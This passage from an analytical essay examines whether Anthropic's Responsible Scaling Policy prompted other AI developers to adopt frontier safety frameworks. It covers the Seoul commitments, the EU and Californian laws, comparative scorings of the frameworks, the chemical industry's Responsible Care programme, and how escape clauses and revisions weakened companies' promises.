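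The commitments were voluntary, with no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure to enforce them. According to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed them at the time but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

Only twelve of the twenty signatories produced a framework that METR counts in its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise, as reported in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell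 Short* (2025).

Even so, the deadline clearly affected when companies published. Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of them later published one, six in February 2025. The obvious reason those six published in the same month is their promise to governments. Admiration for a policy from 2023 would not easily explain the timing. Perhaps a few of the six would have published in a later year without the promise.

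Anthropic may still have influenced the February 2025 group indirectly. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from May 2024, summarized the agreement in one line: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." Anthropic's policy had included thresholds, matching safeguards and a duty to stop eight months earlier. If the British and Korean officials took the design from Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft were following its example through a government request. But the officials could also have got the design from METR or from the British government's own earlier work.

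Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, is a rare case of a company that adopted a policy without facing a deadline. It published its policy in mid-2024, although it was not one of the original Seoul signatories. This is slight evidence that companies adopt such policies because of example or persuasion rather than government pressure. But Magic is only one small company, and a developer some way behind the frontier gives up little by promising to be careful once it gets there.

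### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic?

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic's, so Anthropic is right that both came within months. Both preceded the Seoul commitments, so those commitments cannot have caused them. Zvi Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of the RSP, counts the two frameworks among the RSP's successes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But there are two other plausible reasons why these companies acted when they did.

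One explanation is that the British government asked leading companies, before the Bletchley summit, to set out their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first, a framework for managing risk as a company's models become more capable. The other areas included testing for dangerous abilities, securing model weights and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. By 27 October 2023, the government had listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

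In its reply, an update for the summit dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was working on what became its Preparedness Framework. At the time, it called the planned document a Risk-Informed Development Policy rather than a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI evidently knew that it was writing the same kind of document as Anthropic and wanted a different name for it. Imitation requires that awareness, but OpenAI could have learned the phrase "Responsible Scaling Policy" from METR as easily as from Anthropic.

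The version that OpenAI (2023) adopted on 18 December rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories, before and after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, lists the framework as progress on the commitments the company had made to governments at Bletchley and Seoul. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because a company writing to governments has good reason to describe its work as a response to them. Anthropic likewise has a reason to present the framework as a response to its own work.

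The British request went to several companies at about the same time, so comparing their responses is more informative than comparing a single pair of dates. OpenAI published a full framework within two months of submitting its policies. Google DeepMind took more than six months, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took over fifteen. Inflection never produced one. The companies all described their existing practices to the British government, but the request alone was apparently not enough to make most of them write a policy with thresholds and conditions for stopping.

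OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies sooner than the other companies, which fits two explanations. They competed most directly with Anthropic for researchers who worry about AI, and the race to the top would predict that such companies respond first. But they were also closer to the frontier and probably had more staff already thinking about catastrophic risks, so they might have been the quickest to write such a policy even if Anthropic had never existed.

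The other possible common cause is METR, where the idea for these policies began. METR credits much of the idea's intellectual content to Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky recalls that he and METR worked to develop and pitch the idea in 2023, so other companies may have heard it from them rather than from Anthropic.

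OpenAI's wording also suggests METR's influence. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced the team that would write OpenAI's framework, listed "autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)" among the dangers the team would track. METR was using the same name and abbreviation for an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. OpenAI is very unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently. It may have picked it up from METR directly or from the wider group of researchers who talked to METR, and either could have happened even if Anthropic had not adopted a policy first.

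Anthropic's example was still relevant, despite METR's role. It is much easier to persuade companies to adopt a policy when another company has already done so and gone on raising money and releasing models. Anthropic's lawyers, engineers and directors had all had to accept the document, and METR could show it to other companies as proof that such a policy was possible. British officials could also ask for something that already existed, although the guidance they published differed from Anthropic's policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, judged Anthropic's policy against that guidance in *Responsible Scaling* and concluded that Anthropic and others needed risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

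Google DeepMind is the weaker of Anthropic's two cases because its framework took eight months, compared with three for OpenAI's, and came out four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments. Google may well have timed the publication for the summit, whatever its original reason for writing the document. Because the framework was already published, Google could sign a promise to publish one without taking on much new work. OpenAI was in the same position and said at Seoul that the commitments matched steps it had already taken.

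Other companies also faced some reputational pressure, at least from people who follow AI safety closely. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, few people paid attention to what the three early frameworks said, and the talk was mostly that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans while other companies did not. That should have embarrassed Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but they waited nine more months, until the deadline for their promise to governments.

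The dates show that Seoul did not produce OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI's example did not produce Anthropic's. The February 2025 cluster also shows that a deadline can lead companies to publish sooner. OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence than dates of what it would have done without Anthropic. Anthropic's claim would be much weaker if those records included a serious draft from before 19 September, and much stronger if someone at OpenAI had written that autumn that Anthropic had a policy and OpenAI needed one too.

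The most likely explanation, on the public evidence, is that METR supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could operate under such a policy, and the British government gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a reason to announce something soon. Without Anthropic, those two companies' frameworks would probably have come later or been less alike. It is much less clear that the companies would have had no frameworks at all.

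### How the frameworks became law

All twelve companies had published their frameworks before the main laws on frontier AI frameworks were in place. The European Union's rules came first. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, ten days before OpenAI published its framework, when Anthropic's was the only one, so the frameworks had very little influence on the Act itself. But the Act left the details of its duties for the most capable general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which experts drafted with input from companies over the following year and a half. The companies that published in February 2025 knew that European rules were coming, so anticipation of the law may also have contributed to their decision to publish.

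The final Code appeared in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but those who don't must show another way that they comply with the Act. In the text METR reproduces, signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and reassess them at least every twelve months once a model is on the market.

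The Code also requires a framework to be "at least state-of-the-art," which could turn the race to the top into something like a legal duty. If regulators regard one developer's improvement in risk management as the new state of the art, other signatories may have to match it, even if no recruit or customer has noticed it. The effect will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets the phrase.

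California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is more direct. It requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The term covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the law is unlikely to cover a start-up such as Magic. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and when it will revise the document. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, places similar duties on large developers.

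Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, which is the best evidence for the part of Anthropic's theory that concerns legislation. Karnofsky similarly observes that a requirement to have a policy resembling the RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close. He had hoped that voluntary practices would become the legal minimum if governments turned out to care a lot about AI risk. If they did not, he thought, the voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get.

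Anthropic should share the credit here too, since politicians were interested in responsible scaling almost from the start. METR's September 2023 post cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a press release by a California state senator, both of which discussed the idea. The companies then showed that it was practical. By 2025, a California legislator could point to twelve published frameworks, several from the state's richest companies, and argue that requiring one would not be very burdensome.

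Not all of the voluntary commitments became law. Karnofsky does not think any government has come close to requiring a pause under particular conditions, or even specific ambitious safeguards. SB 53 mostly lets each company decide what its framework promises, then holds the company to those promises. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking an ambitious promise once risked only embarrassment but could now bring a penalty.

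Some developers have responded by keeping separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In its third RSP, it describes the policy as voluntary and says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy's scope elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Californian and European laws to define which models it covers, so those laws are enough to explain why OpenAI wrote it, without assuming that it imitated other companies.

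The same goes for much of what companies published in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These five updates are not evidence of voluntary copying, although Anthropic's example contributed to them if it helped bring about the laws behind the deadlines.

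The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced its newest voluntary practice, Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will publish them too. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents look broadly consistent with the catastrophic risk reports that California's SB 53 requires and the safety reports expected under the European Code. A rival that starts publishing similar reports may therefore be following Anthropic or reusing material it already has to prepare for regulators in California and the EU.

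## How much of the substance was copied

Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, but a company can use the same headings as Anthropic and promise much less under them. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
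| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A way of updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

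The three elements that every company included may require little change, since a company that sells access to a model usually already has some safeguards and some managers responsible for them. Companies more often left out the elements that could delay a product or reveal bad news. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements.

Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. METR found no conditions for halting development in any of their frameworks, and none for halting deployment in Cohere's either. Still, seven of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic wrote down some condition for halting development, which is more than one would expect if they had copied only the parts that did not constrain them.

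METR checked whether an element appears at all, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve companies' frameworks on a percentage scale. No company scored above 50 percent on whether it has a clear policy of pausing development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 50, but the other five companies in METR's count of eight scored 25 or less. The only other company to reach 50 was xAI, which METR had left out of its count. It earned that score for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. These promises are loose enough that two careful groups of readers disagree about which companies have made one.

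Some details look borrowed. Anthropic's staff prepare a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report for the executives who decide on a release, and OpenAI's staff prepare a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for an internal safety group. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to run tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. Naver promises tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, a schedule it is unlikely to have come up with independently. But Naver is an exception on testing schedules, since seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for saying how often they would test.

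### The same risk in different frameworks

Biological weapons are a good test of how much the wording matters because nearly every company lists them. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work.

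Suppose a careless rival has already released a model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each finish a model that can do the same. OpenAI's model is over its threshold because nothing available in 2021 could give that help, and OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Anthropic's model is also over its threshold. But Meta could argue that its model doesn't uniquely enable anything, since the rival's model is already out. The model would then be below the critical level at which Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce the risk, although Meta also had lower levels based on how much a model helps an attacker.

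The other two companies also had ways out. Anthropic wrote that if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," on the grounds that its own model would add little risk. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one when it revised its framework in 2025. Four of the study's five frontier companies therefore let a rival's conduct affect their own requirements.

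This kind of wording is useful because, as the industry body the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out, fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. But if companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. These clauses set out how a company may respond to its least careful rival, whereas a race to the top depends on companies responding to the most careful one.

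Other companies set different thresholds and cover different risks. Magic's threshold requires that a non-expert could synthesize a viable pandemic agent, or that an expert could synthesize a novel biological threat, which is a much higher bar than help with a known weapon. The risks METR lists for Cohere's framework include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, but not biological weapons. Meta and G42 cover biological and cyber threats but not the automation of AI research, one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down in 2026.

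### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and her colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They wanted to know what the frameworks commit each company to do, judged by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which includes looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet and working out how each could lead to harm
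- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, and measures against loss of control
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who checks afterwards

For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company that wrote "we may consider" got a lower score than one that wrote "we will." One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The group published its reasoning for every score.

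Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may explain why a company well behind the frontier came third, since the framework would naturally include things SaferAI looks for.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

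| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

(The study gives 28 and 30 percent in other places for the ceiling on risk analysis, but only 39 is consistent with the overall figure of 54.)

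Even the companies' best commitments are weaker on risk analysis than in any other area. No company says what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of that would be too much. No company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.

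Almost all the frameworks share three gaps. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly describe research they hope will work. All twelve scored zero on commitments not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These scores are for the 2025 documents. The researchers and METR both graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause commitment. Both would have to change their entries for Anthropic after the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published or updated frameworks since then.

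### What the gap implies about a race to the top

Even Anthropic scores 20 points below what it could if it adopted the other companies' good ideas. One would expect more copying if the companies were competing hard to have the best safety practices. The largest gap is in governance, where practices such as risk committees and internal audits have existed in banking and nuclear power for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies have failed to adopt existing governance practices, while methods for risk analysis may still have to be invented.

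The missing governance practices are hard for both sides of the argument about Anthropic to explain. G42 has a formal risk committee of senior managers, but nine of the other eleven companies scored zero for having one. Only Anthropic gives any detail about an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies have no internal audit of their risk management. All of these practices would be much less of a burden than a pause. Amodei would expect them to spread because they are good, and Habryka would expect promises of them to spread because such promises are easy to make.

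Karnofsky's later view, that rivals match whatever outsiders can see, fits better. A journalist can easily see that a company has no safety framework, but few people will read one to find out whether it provides for an internal auditor. Chief executives may also find these practices burdensome, since a committee that can overrule them reduces their power.

The figure of 54 percent exaggerates the gap somewhat, because taking the best of twelve scores also includes the graders' most generous mistakes. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25 percent on some criterion, but each has a one-in-six chance of getting 50 instead. The chance that at least one gets 50 is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89 percent, so the ceiling would usually be twice the median even though the companies were identical. Grading error can't explain a criterion on which one company gets 90 and most get zero, but it could explain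 part of the gap on criteria where every company scores in the middle.

Some of the best practices also come from companies outside the frontier group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders could learn from them, although it is easier for a company some way behind the frontier, such as Magic, to make promises.

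A more basic problem is that these scores come from a single period, so they cannot show a race, which is a change over time. SaferAI also rated companies in 2024, but those ratings covered research papers and reports on individual models as well as frameworks, so comparing the two sets cannot show whether the companies have been catching up with each other. A median of 18 percent could be a poor result after two years of copying, or a large improvement on early 2023, when almost no such documents existed.

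Scores for documents also cover little of how companies actually behave. A company gets credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything, but not for a safeguard it uses and leaves out of its framework. Amazon scored highest for protecting model weights partly because it wrote nearly three pages on the subject and named its encryption standards, though its actual security may or may not be better than Google's. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also looks at companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

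Judging by the documents, the companies that followed Anthropic adopted the general design. Ten of the eleven included more than half of METR's nine elements, and five included all nine. But the companies seldom adopted wording precise enough for an outsider to say that a company had broken its promise.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have adopted voluntary codes, and in the case of the American chemical industry, researchers could measure whether the companies that signed behaved better. The industry was very unpopular in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered when others were careless.

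In October 1989, the industry's main trade association responded with the Responsible Care programme, which all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to work on reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own targets, much as AI companies set their own thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and although the association could expel a member, it had never done so.

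King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two possible effects of a shared industry code. Companies might learn from each other, come to share higher standards and shame the laggards into improving. Or the worst polluters might join to hide among the others, and members might sign the code without doing what it requires. The code could then hide poor performance, because it makes companies look alike to outsiders who cannot see what they do.

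King and Lenox could test this because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry. They counted a plant as dirty if it released more than that. They then averaged the results for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

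Dirtier firms, large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is therefore that the programme did not make its members improve faster, rather than that it held them back. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their pollution more carefully.

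The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after the programme began, but mainly among firms that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the non-members. If that is right, a voluntary code can affect companies that never sign it, so comparing members with non-members is a poor way to measure its total effect. Comparing AI companies that have frameworks with those that do not would have the same problem.

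The programme does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could apparently get much of the reputational benefit without cleaning up any faster than their competitors.

The programme had a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that taking part reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Members may have had more reason to follow the safety rules than the pollution rules, because an explosion damages their own plant, whereas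 pollution mostly harms other people.

King and Lenox thought that the programme needed "informed outsiders" who could inspect companies and penalize those that cheated. From 2005, it required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

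Outside audits may have done more elsewhere. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment, and certification requires an outside audit. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest. In another 2005 article, Potoski and Prakash conjecture that the audits discourage deliberate rule-breaking, while the standard itself helps companies that break rules out of ignorance. But companies choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may have been more willing to improve from the start.

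An experiment in India gives a clearer idea of when audits work. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the true figure was 59 percent. For one group of plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives so that they had less reason to please the plants. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

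Few AI companies have promised outside audits of their frameworks, and those promises vary in what an auditor may examine. G42 commits to an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedure without judging whether its models were safe.

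## Whether companies kept their promises when rivals pressed ahead

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Some revisions added oversight or tidied the wording, but others loosened a promise. By July 2026, Anthropic's most demanding commitments depended on what its competitors did.

A company might loosen a safety promise because a rival has gone ahead without safeguards, because it fears that one will, or because keeping the promise is about to become expensive. Sceptics such as Oliver Habryka expect expense to be the main reason. The wording and timing of companies' revisions give some evidence of whether they are right.

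### How the escape clauses widened

Anthropic's first policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency," which would not have covered an ordinary competitor releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In October 2024, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover that case. It now applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, while the summary at the front still described the policy as a public commitment, as it did in the May 2025 version, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

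OpenAI added its own clause six months later. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it set three further conditions:

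- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim

This is stricter than Anthropic's clause because Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

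OpenAI's staff had clearly read Anthropic's policy. They wrote in a footnote that their Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated RSP, and in another they credited Meta's framework with informing some of their criteria. These footnotes are much better evidence of influence than publication dates. OpenAI does not credit anyone for the escape clause, but the Anthropic document it cites contained a similar one, so OpenAI may have picked up the clause from Anthropic along with a good reporting practice.

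The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because the more risk one company has created, the easier it is for the others to call their own contribution negligible. Suppose a rival's release has created a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and OpenAI's model would add half a percentage point if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards. Half a point looks small next to ten, but a company that was the only source of danger would presumably find a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe alarming. If four companies each dismissed an increase of that size, they would together add about two points.

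Fortune (2025) reported that under its new framework, OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Experts disagreed about the framework, though several praised OpenAI for publishing the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it criticized OpenAI for seldom specifying how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment."

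Counting Google DeepMind's clause and Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold, four leading companies had some way out of their commitments if rivals pressed ahead within about a year of Anthropic's broader clause. They did not all need to get the idea from Anthropic, since any lawyer reviewing a promise to stop would probably ask what happens if a competitor doesn't.

### Changes made shortly before a promise fell due

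Anthropic made several other changes that were unrelated to competitors. Some came when a promise was about to require something of the company, or soon after the company had trouble keeping that promise.

| Date of change | Earlier promise | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test every six months | The latest tests had finished three days late |
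| March 2025 | Define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dropped | Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May |
| May 2025 | Protect ASL-3 models against most insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month |
| February 2026 | Make a written safety case once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold removed | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said this was increasingly hard to rule out |

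In May 2025, Anthropic changed how its ASL-3 security standard treated theft by employees. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological threats in question involve many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

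That is a reasonable argument about which danger is larger, but a thief could also publish the weights, letting anyone run the model without its filters. The timing also makes the change look less minor, because Anthropic loosened the standard just before it had to meet it.

The pattern has a more innocent explanation. A company learns most about a promise when it tries to carry it out, so it will tend to find badly written rules just before they apply, even if it has no wish to escape them. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its staff to run tests frequently instead of improving them. In March 2025, it added new thresholds beyond ASL-3, so it had not simply stopped planning ahead. It also activated ASL-3 although it was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold.

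Still, a company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that a rule is too weak. Anthropic did tighten some rules, for instance by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But the changes in the table were all convenient for Anthropic, and it did not cite a rival to justify any of the first three. They fit Habryka's explanation better than the idea that competitors forced Anthropic to make them.

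### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The largest change was that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It also stopped listing the safeguards it would need for capability levels well beyond its current models. Anthropic had planned to require security against state-backed hackers at the next capability level, roughly what RAND calls Security Level 4. In the new policy, this became a recommendation for the whole industry.

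For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and separately those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. The two lists are nearly the same for models that could help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon, because Anthropic already has those protections. They differ for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even a leading state could not misuse or steal the model, and that even the company's own chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all its critical development work, and test its models' behaviour.

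Anthropic weakened its promise about safeguards it did not yet have, but Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use. It kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and the annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

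The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report covers every released model and the more dangerous unreleased ones. In it, Anthropic must explain how much risk it thinks remains and why the benefits justify it. It must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is in effect the old escape clause with more procedural requirements. Anthropic no longer has to suspend a rule to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous, but it must make the argument in public.

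The Roadmap lists goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could match the combined jailbreak findings of the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is progress on a useful safeguard, but Anthropic chose the goal, wrote the test and judged the result, and the goal did not require it to delay anything.

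Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the rest went on, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added in the next sentence that "this situation has not yet arisen," which bears on whether rivals forced the change. Anthropic kept that sentence in the July 2026 version.

Anthropic therefore changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do. The sentence is not evidence that competitors had been behaving well, though. Anthropic had not paused, so when it dropped the promise, it had no direct evidence of how rivals would respond to a pause at the frontier. It relied on a judgment about what they wanted, which Holden Karnofsky has explained at length.

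Anthropic withdrew the promise before a case arose that clearly required it to stop. The company says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Strictly speaking, that makes the change a withdrawal rather than a breach. The distinction matters because a company that announces a change gives critics and governments a chance to react, though it matters much less to anyone who relied on the promise to hold at exactly that point.

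### Whether the rewrite was an improvement

Williams and Freund give the most useful account of the change in an analysis published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They point out that the old and new policies were both conditional but had different starting points. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

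Anthropic usually cannot see what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, it kept the strong safeguards when it didn't know, because it needed evidence to relax them, whereas under the new policy it keeps the weaker ones. Two policies with the same written conditions could therefore lead to very different conduct.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as promised and, by its own account, fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

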